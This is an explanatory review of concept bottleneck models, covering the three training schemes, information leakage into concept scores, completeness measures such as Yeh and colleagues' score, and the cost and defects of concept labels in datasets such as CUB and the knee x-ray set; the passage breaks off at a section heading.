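# Concept bottleneck models: the cost of labelled concepts and the effect of an incomplete concept set

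## Background: predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of properties that people have named in advance, called concepts, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Given a photograph of a bird, a CBM might score "black wings", "long tail" and "hooked bill", and then derive the species from these scores. A birdwatcher who disputes the result can look at the scores, notice that "hooked bill" is too high, and correct it. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to species through layers of unnamed numbers, so the birdwatcher would have no such scores to inspect.

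Researchers built classifiers of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but networks trained directly from input to answer soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks and came close to the accuracy of directly trained ones on bird photographs and knee x-rays. The literature has grown quickly since then. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, about 50 of them from 2025.

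Much of that work addresses one of two problems. The first is that training requires examples labelled with every concept, which costs far more than labelling them with the answer alone. The second is that the list of concepts may omit a property the task depends on. The model then either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in the scores for other concepts.

### The two functions

Here x is the photograph, y is the species, and c is the list of true concept values, each 1 if the bird has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The concept predictor g turns the photograph into one score per concept, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f turns those scores into a species, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)).

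Most of the computation happens in g. It usually consists of a backbone followed by a layer with one output per concept. The backbone is a large network, already trained on other images, that turns the photograph into a vector of features. Each output is a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the concept is present. The label predictor is often a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the products, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. If a photograph yields 0.9 for "black wings", 0.8 for "long tail" and 0.1 for "hooked bill", anyone can see how much each score added to the total for "grackle".

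Task accuracy measures how often the model predicts the correct species, and concept accuracy measures how often its concept predictions are correct.

### Three ways to train

Training needs a loss for each function. L_C is the penalty for a concept score that differs from its label, and L_Y is the penalty for predicting the wrong species. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

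| Scheme | What training minimises, summed over the examples | What f receives during training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) for g; L_Y(f(c), y) for f | True concept values |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) for g; then L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f, with g fixed | Predicted scores |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) for both at once | Predicted scores, which keep changing to suit f |

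Independent training trains g without the species labels and trains f on the true concept labels instead of g's predicted scores. Those labels are all zeros and ones, so f doesn't learn to distinguish a score of 0.97 from one of 0.93. The disadvantage is that at test time f must use g's scores, which, unlike its training inputs, are fractional and sometimes wrong.

Sequential training removes that mismatch because f learns from the scores that g produces. It also lets f use any pattern in those scores, including patterns unrelated to the named concepts.

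Joint training also adjusts g to reduce the error on the species. The score for "black wings" can then move away from its label if that helps to identify the species, and λ controls how far. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit, while as λ approaches zero the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary classifier.

### The assumption, and what happens when it fails

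The design assumes that the photograph (x) adds no information about the species (y) once the true concept values (c) are known. This is written I(y; x | c) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another, and the bar means "given". Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) call this the Markovian assumption in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept set that satisfies it is complete, and several researchers have proposed scores for how far a set is from complete.

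For example, suppose two equally common bird species, A and B, both have black wings and a long tail. Species A has red eyes and species B has yellow eyes, but the concept list doesn't include eye colour. The true values of "black wings" and "long tail" are both 1 for every bird. A clear photograph shows which species a bird belongs to, but the concepts give each species a probability of 1/2, so I(y; x | c) is one bit instead of zero.

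Accuracy may fall. If f receives only zeros and ones, its input is the same for every bird, so it can do no better than 50%. Havasi and colleagues call a CBM hard if it passes on only these binary values and soft if it passes on the fractional scores. They attribute the lower accuracy of hard CBMs partly to missing concepts and partly to the usual g, which predicts each concept on its own and so cannot represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other.

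Suppose that species A and B both have black wings but differ in eye colour. In a soft CBM, g might give "black wings" a score of 0.97 on species A and 0.93 on species B. Both scores are confident and correct, so concept accuracy stays at 100%. But f can use a threshold of 0.95 to identify the species correctly every time, because the "black wings" score also encodes eye colour.

This arrangement can lower the total loss in joint training. Under the usual logarithmic loss, lowering species B's score from 0.97 to 0.93 raises the average concept loss from about 0.03 to about 0.05 per bird, but the species loss can drop from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, towards zero. The total loss can therefore fall for any concept-loss weight λ below about 33. A narrower gap between the two scores would raise the concept loss by less. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for their joint bird model.

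This is called leakage, meaning that the concept scores carry information about the answer that the true concept values do not, or I(y; ĉ | c) > 0. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) examines scores one at a time and distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, the score for a concept reveals more about the answer than the concept's true value does, as with the eyes above. In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept reveals more about a different concept than the true values would, as when the "black wings" score also reveals the shape of the bill.

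A joint CBM can encode a missing concept in its scores for other concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using an artificial task with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two of them held. They trained a joint CBM with labels for only two of the concepts. It reached an AUC of 0.999 (a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a network given the true values of those two concepts reached 0.875. Each of the CBM's two concept scores also predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, even though the concepts were unrelated.

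In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using CBMs with only one concept in the bottleneck. They compared these with a baseline predictor that received only the true value of that concept. The baseline's root mean square error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint CBM's error with a single concept was between 0.44 and 0.50, only slightly worse than the 0.42 it achieved with all ten. The independent and sequential CBMs had errors close to the baseline's, though the sequential CBM's error was a little lower than the baseline's for nine of the ten concepts.

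That small gap is probably not an accident, because sequential training can leak too, even though it never trains g on the task labels. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They removed every four and five from the data, trained g on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", froze it, and then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones. Both concepts were false for every image, so f could only have guessed from their true values, with 50% accuracy. It reached 69% using g's scores. A score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance differs systematically between ones and eights.

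### Corrections, bypasses and faithful scores

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one at test time, and f then recomputes the answer. This changes the input to f but does not imply that the concept causes the outcome. In an example from Koh and colleagues, knee swelling does not cause arthritis, but correcting a wrong "swelling" score can still improve the predicted grade because swelling and arthritis are correlated.

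Leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. In the two-species example, suppose the model gives a bird of species B a "black wings" score of 0.93. A birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black and sets the score to 1. The new score is above the 0.95 threshold, so the model switches from the right species to the wrong one.

Some designers handle an incomplete concept list explicitly by adding a side channel, which is any path from the input to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. For example, a few unlabelled outputs alongside the concept scores could carry eye colour without affecting the "black wings" score. Koh and colleagues pointed out that the side channel may also carry information about the named concepts. If it carries wing colour, correcting the "black wings" score changes only part of the information f receives about the wings. A side channel also does not guarantee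 clean concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their three-concept model an unlabelled output for the missing concept, that output did not reliably align with it, and the named scores still leaked.

Most authors treat leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete and that a model without any leakage is then too inaccurate to use. The supporting experiment used a standard collection of bird photographs with only 22 labelled concepts. One model had 500 unlabelled outputs alongside the 22 concept scores, and it was also trained to predict the species correctly when all 22 scores were replaced with their true values. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM, with almost the same concept accuracy, and it responded well to interventions.

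This is good evidence that interventions can still work despite leakage if training prepares f for them. It is weaker evidence that leakage does not harm explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga grants that the 22 concepts only partly explain the leaky model's answers, but replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list also gives only a partial explanation. This reply seems to overlook that a reader can trace each mistake a hard CBM makes to the listed concepts, even though a short list leads to more mistakes.

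A concept score may also fail to track the property it is named after. Here, a concept is faithful if its score tracks the presence of the named property in the task's own data. Faithfulness is distinct from the absence of leakage. The score in the example tracked black wings perfectly but still leaked, while a score that responds to dark backgrounds may carry little information about wings or species. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for signs of unfaithfulness with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences an output. For "wing pattern", the influential pixels covered the entire bird in both the independent and the joint CBM. They caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept scores, so the maps suggest unfaithfulness but do not establish it.

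### How a vision-language model scores a phrase

A vision-language model can score concepts without any labelled bird photographs. The most common choice in CBM research is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs to vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with accompanying text, using a loss that pulls each image's vector towards that of its own text and pushes it away from those of the other texts in the batch. To score a concept, a user encodes the photograph and a phrase such as "a bird with black wings", then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A higher cosine means a better fit, but it is not a probability. To get something closer to one, the user scores several competing phrases, multiplies the cosines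 by a scaling factor (the inverse of the "temperature"), and applies the softmax function, which converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. Each phrase's share therefore depends on which other phrases are included.

### Choosing, labelling and checking

"Concept supervision" covers three separate jobs: choosing the concepts, detecting them in data, and checking the result. Knab and colleagues distinguish the first two, which they call semantics and grounding, and it helps to treat checking separately as well. A method that automates one job may not automate the others.

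Choosing the concepts means deciding, for example, that "black wings" belongs on the list and "eye colour" does not. An ornithologist can make the list, or a language model can propose one. Concepts left out at this step make the set incomplete, and labelling the others carefully does not add them back.

Labelling means recording which birds in the training photographs have black wings, for example. Koh and colleagues used a collection of 11,788 bird photographs and 112 attributes, so instance-level annotation, with one yes-or-no entry for each attribute in each photograph, takes about 1.3 million entries. Class-level annotation gives every bird of a species the same values and needs only 22,400 entries for the 200 species, but it marks the wings as black even in photographs that don't show them. A vision-language model can also fill in the entries, but these surrogate labels inherit the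 model's systematic errors. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes CLIP as behaving like a bag of words and as unreliable at matching attributes to objects, so "black wings and a white belly" may score much like "white wings and a black belly". *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that CLIP ignores negation altogether, so "a bird without black wings" can't be used to test for absence.

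Checking concept accuracy means comparing the trained model's concept scores with reliable labels on photographs not used in training. If CLIP produces both the training and test labels, a CBM that reproduces CLIP's mistakes will get a perfect score, so the test labels must come from another source, usually a person. Agreement with those labels establishes only concept accuracy. Leakage needs separate tests, and Knab and colleagues find no standard protocol for measuring either leakage or the quality of grounding.

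## Fully annotated concepts: the original model on birds and knee x-rays

Koh and colleagues ran their 2020 experiments on two datasets in which other people had already chosen the concepts and recorded their values. This is close to the best case for a CBM.

The bird photographs come from a collection usually called CUB, described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011). Its 312 yes-or-no attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled all 11,788 photographs for these attributes. Koh and colleagues kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

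The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each showing one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of how severe the arthritis looks on an x-ray. Radiologists had also scored 18 other features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of these, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. That left too few positive examples to learn from, and including the rare features made the predicted grades worse. A concept can therefore be left out because it is rare, even if it matters when it occurs.

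Some of the x-ray values are assumptions. Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists scored these features only in people who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zero for everyone else. They then merged grades 0 and 1, which the zeros can't distinguish, and this gives the scale from 0 to 3. Filling in zeros probably also makes the concepts look more informative than they are, because every knee filled in this way has the lowest grade.

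### Accuracy

The table gives errors on test data. For birds, these are the percentages of species predictions and of concept predictions that were wrong. For x-rays, they are root mean square errors, measured in grades for the task and in standard deviations for the concepts. The ordinary network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained afterwards to predict the concepts from the network's features.

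| Model | Birds: species | Birds: concepts | X-rays: grade | X-rays: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.175 | 0.093 | 0.441 | 0.680 |

On x-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential and joint CBMs did slightly better than the ordinary network. On birds, the joint CBM made 2.4 more mistakes per hundred photographs than the ordinary network, and the independent CBM made 6.5 more. Leakage may explain part of the joint CBM's advantage, and its low concept error on birds doesn't rule that out.

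The x-ray CBMs also needed fewer x-rays. A sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. But each x-ray needs ten concept values as well as a grade, so the CBM still needs 2.75 times as many labels in total. Koh and colleagues argue that this trade-off can be worthwhile in medicine, where a new training example may require an invasive procedure, but a doctor already reading an x-ray can add a few annotations with little extra work. The bird CBMs showed no comparable reduction in the data needed.

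They offer a partial explanation from linear regression. Suppose the input has d dimensions, the k concepts are linear functions of the input plus noise with variance σ_C², and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The excess error is the part of the error that more training data would remove. As the training set grows, the independent CBM's excess error, divided by that of a direct regression, is at most

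((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

If there is one concept per hundred input dimensions and the concepts' noise variance is a tenth of the answer's, the ratio is at most 0.1. So a CBM gains most when there are few concepts and people can label them more reliably than the answer. The derivation assumes that the concept set is complete, meaning that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts.

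In a further experiment, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network had a 62.7% error rate in identifying species, against 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs. Several species share each concept, so "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds during training, and background was a poorer clue to the concept than to the species.

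### Corrections

To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones. On x-rays, they started with the concept whose correction had helped most on validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent CBM did best, as expected, since its label predictor was trained on true values. A joint CBM with λ at 0.01 instead of 1 performed slightly worse when they corrected its concepts.

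On birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour settled every wing-colour attribute. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several randomly chosen groups. They set the attributes of hidden body parts to 0 so that the simulated expert wouldn't report something invisible. For visible parts, the expert always gave the value recorded for the species. They call the results optimistic because real birdwatchers make mistakes and birds of the same species differ.

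### The price of the labels

Labelling 312 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs takes about 3.7 million judgements. Wah and colleagues grouped the attributes into 28 questions per photograph, or about 330,000 questions in total. For example, a worker who picked one of 15 belly colours labelled 15 attributes at once.

An ornithologist with a field guide could fill in the 22,400 entries of a class-level table directly. Koh and colleagues instead computed their table from the 3.7 million judgements, so it didn't save any labelling.

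The files of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* include the number of seconds a worker spent on each attribute label, but Wah and colleagues report neither the total time nor the price. Patterson and Hays (2016) give a price for a job of similar size in *COCO Attributes*. Their workers checked 196 attributes for 20,112 people, animals and other objects in photographs. Three workers labelled each object, and the job cost about $7,240. At that rate, 3.7 million judgements, each made by one worker, would cost about $2,250.

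This is a small sum for a research project, but it pays for untrained workers who tick boxes quickly, and it grows with the dataset. Patterson and Hays estimated that labelling 285,000 objects in the same way would cost $102,600. They reduced the estimate to $26,712 by showing more images per task and asking only about the 10% of attributes most likely to apply, given the type of object and the answers so far. This saving is possible because an average object had only about nine of the 196 attributes. The x-ray features need radiologists, whose labels can't be costed from these prices.

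### One label for every crow

The bird labels were noisy because a single non-expert had answered each question, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow got that label. The x-ray concepts kept their instance-level values, so two knees with the same grade could have different features.

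The vote removes random mistakes, but it also removes real differences between photographs. Besides marking hidden wings as black, it gives males, females and young birds of a species the same labels even when they look different. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that the vote raises performance but can harm fairness. For a user study with two species of sparrow, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used only photographs that clearly showed every relevant body part, so that participants could check the concepts.

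Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much the vote changes the labels. The species labels match the original per-photograph labels on about 82% of entries, so about 20 of a bird's 112 values differ. In nearly two thirds of these disagreements, a worker had marked an attribute as present and the vote changed it to absent. The reverse, which can happen when a bird's wings are hidden in the photograph, is less common.

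They infer that a CBM that predicted only what each photograph shows would score about 82% against the species labels. Koh and colleagues' models scored about 97%, which would mean that they inferred many values from the species. But 82% is too low as a ceiling, because some of the disagreements are workers' mistakes, and in those cases a model that predicted the bird's visible features correctly would match the vote.

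In a second, more direct experiment, Saralajew and colleagues built a CBM that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could find the patch behind every score. After training on species labels, the patch was close to the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often scored the body, wings and tail from a patch on the head, because the head is a good clue to the species and the species determines every label. After training on per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body. For tails and legs, the figure was below 10% with both kinds of label, so better labels only partly fixed the problem.

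The same effect occurs with playing cards, even without labelling mistakes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, generated pictures of three cards, with the individual cards as concepts and the poker hand as the answer. When the cards varied freely within each type of hand, typically 70% to 80% of the pixels' positive influence on a concept score came from the correct card. In another version, each type of hand always had the same three cards, so every "straight flush" was the two, three and four of hearts. The influence then came mostly from the wrong parts of the picture, although concept accuracy was above 99.9% in both versions. Cards that always appear together have identical labels, so training does not push the model to tell them apart. The saliency maps used to measure influence are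 an uncertain guide, but the difference between the versions is hard to explain by the method alone.

### Is the bird set complete?

If no two species have the same row in the table, the 112 values in a row determine the species, so the concept set is complete. Eight yes-or-no attributes could in principle distinguish 200 species, since they allow 256 combinations, and the table has 112 attributes. Saralajew and colleagues describe the rows as unique to each species, but they don't report how many rows are distinct or how many attributes separate the most similar pair.

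If the concept labels are right, missing concepts can't explain the independent CBM's 24% error on birds, because a linear layer can assign 200 distinct rows of zeros and ones to their species without mistakes. The errors must come from the concept scores, about four of which were on the wrong side of the threshold per photograph on average, or from the label predictor not having been trained on fractional inputs.

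This completeness holds for the species table but not for the photographs. Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers to predict the species from the per-photograph labels for the same 112 attributes, and the best reached only 37.5% accuracy. Workers' mistakes account for some of the loss, and hidden body parts and similar-looking species probably account for much of the rest. A joint CBM trained on these labels identified 58.2% of the birds, compared with 72.6% for one trained on the values in the species table. Because 58.2% is well above 37.5%, the first CBM's scores must contain information beyond the labels. This could be leakage or visible detail that the workers missed.

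The standard bird benchmark is therefore a poor test of what happens when concepts are missing. Researchers testing this usually delete attributes. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, uses a version with only 22 of the 112 attributes.

### Few alternatives

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. CUB appears in 72 of them. The table lists the ten most common datasets and the defects the review found in each. "Missing" means some concept values were never recorded, for example because a body part was out of sight, and "subjective" means annotators may reasonably disagree about a concept.

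| Dataset | Task | Examples | Concepts | Papers | Defects of the concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | Noisy, missing |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | Noisy, subjective |
| SkinCon | Skin lesions | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | Noisy, subjective |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | Subjective |
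| CheXpert | Chest x-rays | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| OAI | Knee arthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | Missing (noise not checked) |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 200 | 7 | 4 | Subjective |
| CEBaB | Restaurant reviews | 15,089 | 4 | 4 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| DTD | Material textures | 5,640 | 47 | 4 | Subjective |

All ten datasets have defects. The animal dataset AwA2, the second most popular, also has one set of labels per species, which *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) calls a limitation. Skirzyński and colleagues add that in half of the datasets, including CUB, correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose. In response, they built artificial datasets, including pictures of robots whose features are all known.

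CheXpert is the largest of the ten, and its size depends on automatic labelling. Furby and colleagues report that the labels for its 223,414 training x-rays were extracted this way from radiologists' written reports. Radiologists labelled only the 902 x-rays reserved for validation and testing.

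## The completeness score: measuring what a concept set leaves out

Koh and colleagues' CBMs made more mistakes on bird photographs than an ordinary network did. Missing concepts could explain the gap, but so could wrong concept scores or a label predictor that was too simple. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a completeness score, which measures how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts accounts for. They designed it to explain ordinary networks after training, so applying it to a CBM takes some care.

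### The terms of the score

The method splits a trained network in two at one of its later layers. The first part turns an image into activations, and the second part, h, turns those activations into an answer. A concept is a direction in the space of activations. The method scores a concept separately for each patch of the image by taking the inner product of the concept's direction with the patch's activations, which is larger the more closely the two align. It sets scores below a threshold to zero, because a low score means only that the concept is absent.

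The second part of the network can't use these scores directly, because it expects activations. Yeh and colleagues therefore train a small network, r, to turn the scores back into activations, which they then pass to h. The completeness score is

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance).

A_concepts is the best accuracy that any choice of r can achieve from the concept scores, A_network is the accuracy of the intact network, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they recover all of the network's accuracy. For example, one network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and a set of four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97. If chance is 50%, those concepts gave an accuracy of about 89%.

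Nobody can try every possible r, so Yeh and colleagues trained one with 500 hidden units. A better r might raise the score. They kept h fixed because they wanted the result to depend on the network they were explaining, and because training r alone takes much less compute than training a new classifier.

With one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no answer, r doesn't need to be trained. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for this case, which amounts to guessing the network's most common answer for each value of the concept. Suppose half the birds have black wings, and the network answers "grackle" for 90% of those birds and 20% of the others. Guessing "grackle" for birds with black wings and "not grackle" for the rest then matches the network's answer 85% of the time.

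The score depends on how concepts combine to determine the answer. Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of ten unrelated concepts are present, and each is present half the time. All ten concepts together have a completeness of 1, but any nine have a completeness of 0, because the answer still depends on whether the tenth is present. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) sensibly suggests labelling more concepts when the score is low, but in this example adding a ninth concept to a set of eight would leave the score at 0.

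### Finding concepts and dividing the credit

Yeh and colleagues also used the score to find concepts without labels. Their method adjusts the concept directions and r together to make the correct answer more likely. It also rewards directions that lie close to their most similar image patches and penalises directions that resemble each other.

These extra terms are needed because a complete set can be meaningless to people. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under strict assumptions, principal components maximise a squared-error version of completeness. Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most, and they may not match anything a person would name.

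To divide the score among the concepts, they use ConceptSHAP, which adapts the Shapley value from game theory. For concept i in a set of m concepts, its share is

s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other concepts. This is the average amount by which concept i raises completeness when the concepts are added in random order. Suppose "black wings" alone has a completeness of 0.5, "red eyes" alone has 0.3, and the two together have 0.9. "Black wings" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55. "Red eyes" gets 0.35, and the shares add up to 0.9. In the example with ten concepts, each gets a tenth, even though none is useful without the other nine.

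The Shapley value is the only division of the completeness score that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and if two completeness scores are combined in a weighted sum, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its shares of the two scores. Computing the shares exactly requires a completeness score for every subset of the concepts, or about 9 quadrillion scores for 53 concepts, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the shares by regression.

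The first test of the discovery method used artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. Twenty graduate students looked at the image patches closest to each discovered concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Everyone shown the new method's concepts identified all five relevant shapes. The averages for the alternatives, which included principal components and two kinds of clustering, were between 2.75 and 3.9 shapes.

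On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the method found 53 distinct concepts and achieved higher completeness than the alternatives. One was grass, which was important for identifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A network may rely on grass to identify a rabbit, even though a zoologist wouldn't list it as a property of the animal. A set that is complete for a network can therefore include concepts that an expert would leave out.

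For the film reviews, the four concepts had shares of the completeness score of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to 0.90, not the reported completeness of 0.97, perhaps because of the estimation method. Adding phrases typical of the first concept, such as "wasting my time", to the end of reviews lowered the average predicted score from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases typical of the second concept lowered it only to 0.364, even though that concept had the larger share. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept is better at detecting mildly negative reviews. A concept's share of completeness therefore does not have to match the size of its effect on a prediction.

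### A rough score for the bird models

The independent CBM identified 76.0% of the birds and the ordinary network 82.5%. A random guess among 200 species is right 0.5% of the time, so the CBM's completeness is roughly

(76.0 − 0.5) / (82.5 − 0.5) = 75.5 / 82.0 ≈ 0.92.

The joint CBM identified 80.1%, which gives 79.6 / 82.0 ≈ 0.97.

This only approximates the original definition. Yeh and colleagues pass a network's concept scores back through the same network's later layers, whereas Koh and colleagues trained their CBMs and their ordinary network separately, so their models differ in more than the bottleneck. The definition also uses the best accuracy achievable from the scores. The bird CBMs predict labels with a single linear layer, which independent training fits to the true concept values instead of the scores, so a better label predictor might raise the 0.92.

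The result also depends on the network used for comparison. Koh and colleagues trained another network without a bottleneck, with concept prediction as an extra task, and it identified 83.8% of the birds. Compared with that network, the two CBMs score 0.91 and 0.96.

Both CBMs use the same 112 concepts, so the joint CBM's higher figure can't come from a better concept set. The joint CBM's concept predictions are slightly more accurate, but task leakage may also have raised the figure.

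Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained a label predictor on the true values of the 112 concepts and reached an accuracy of 1.000, so the concept table distinguishes all 200 species. The 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that the concept set lacks 8% of the necessary information.

### Three senses of completeness

"Completeness" can refer to the information in the true concept values, the information in the predicted scores, or the information a linear layer can extract from those scores.

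In the earlier example, both species have black wings and a long tail, but a leaking CBM encodes their eye colour in the "black wings" score. In the second example, a bird belongs to species A if it has black wings or a long tail but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. A hard CBM predicts both concepts perfectly. The table shows the best possible accuracy in each case.

| Example | Any predictor, true values | Any predictor, predicted scores | Linear layer, predicted scores |
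|---|---|---|---|
| Eye colour missing, leaking CBM | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Either property but not both, perfect hard CBM | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Only the accuracy of predictions made from the true concept values measures whether the concept list is complete. Predicted concept scores can lose information through mistakes, gain it through leakage, or do both at once. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues uses concept scores computed from the network's activations, so it can't separate what the named concepts contribute from what leaks through them.

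A linear layer can make a complete concept set look incomplete. Parisini and colleagues changed three artificial tasks so that the answer became a non-linear function of the concepts, and the accuracy of a linear layer given the true concept values fell from 1.000 to between 0.687 and 0.859. Removing concepts from the original tasks instead lowered the accuracy to between 0.655 and 0.786. On a bird dataset, removing a large share of the concepts lowered it from 1.000 to 0.836.

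Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concept values, starting with a linear one. If more flexible predictors do much better, the linear layer is the problem. If even the most flexible ones do poorly, the concept set is probably incomplete. This is a good test, but it requires reliable concept labels and enough examples to train a flexible predictor.

### How many concepts to include

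Adding a concept can't reduce the information in the true concept values, but it can reduce accuracy when there are few training examples. *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) analyses this trade-off for CBMs that use CLIP or a similar model to score concepts.

They assume that the answer is a linear function of a d-dimensional embedding, that the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, and that each concept is a direction in the embedding. They then compare a linear model that uses k concepts with one that uses the whole embedding. With n training examples, their formula for the expected squared error of the concept model is

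R_concepts = [1 − n(d − k) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · R_direct + n · [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · ε.

R_direct is the error of the model that uses the whole embedding. The misspecification, ε, measures the part of the true answer function that no combination of the concept directions can express. The first term favours a small set, because fewer concepts mean fewer weights to learn. The second term favours a set that covers everything relevant, and it matters more as the number of examples grows.

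The formula's numbers are unreliable. With 512 dimensions, 50 concepts, 100 examples and no misspecification, it gives an error equal to 82% of the direct model's. The error should be zero, because the answers contain no noise and 100 examples are then normally enough to determine 50 weights exactly. The mistake comes from a step in the proof that replaces the pseudoinverse of a matrix product with the product of the pseudoinverses in reverse order, which isn't valid in general. The qualitative argument still makes sense, and in this example the advantage of a small set is larger than the formula gives.

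The experiments support the qualitative argument. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar used GPT-4 to propose concepts for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested sets of 20, 30 and 50 concepts. Smaller sets did better with fewer than about 100 training images, and larger sets with more than about 200. On images of birds, food and textures, CBMs beat a linear classifier trained on CLIP embeddings with fewer than ten images per class, but lost to it with many more.

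Their method for choosing concepts follows from this trade-off. A language model proposes a concept, and the method discards it if the concept's score hardly varies between images. Otherwise, the method keeps the concept only if adding it lowers the estimated error on images held out from training. On CIFAR-10, the resulting concept sets beat those of another method that also takes its concepts from a language model, by more than 7 percentage points at every training size.

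The content of the concepts matters as well as their number. If most training photographs show dogs outdoors and cats indoors, a concept that CLIP places close to "outdoors" will make the prediction depend on the background. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore checked by hand that their concepts for cats and dogs did not describe the surroundings. They also warn that if CLIP scores one concept unreliably, the errors can distort the weights of the others.

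A concept set can have low misspecification even if its concepts don't match their names. Any 512 linearly independent directions span a 512-dimensional embedding, so ε is zero whatever phrases they came from. This helps explain why even random concepts can reach high accuracy.

### Newer measures and a leaking model

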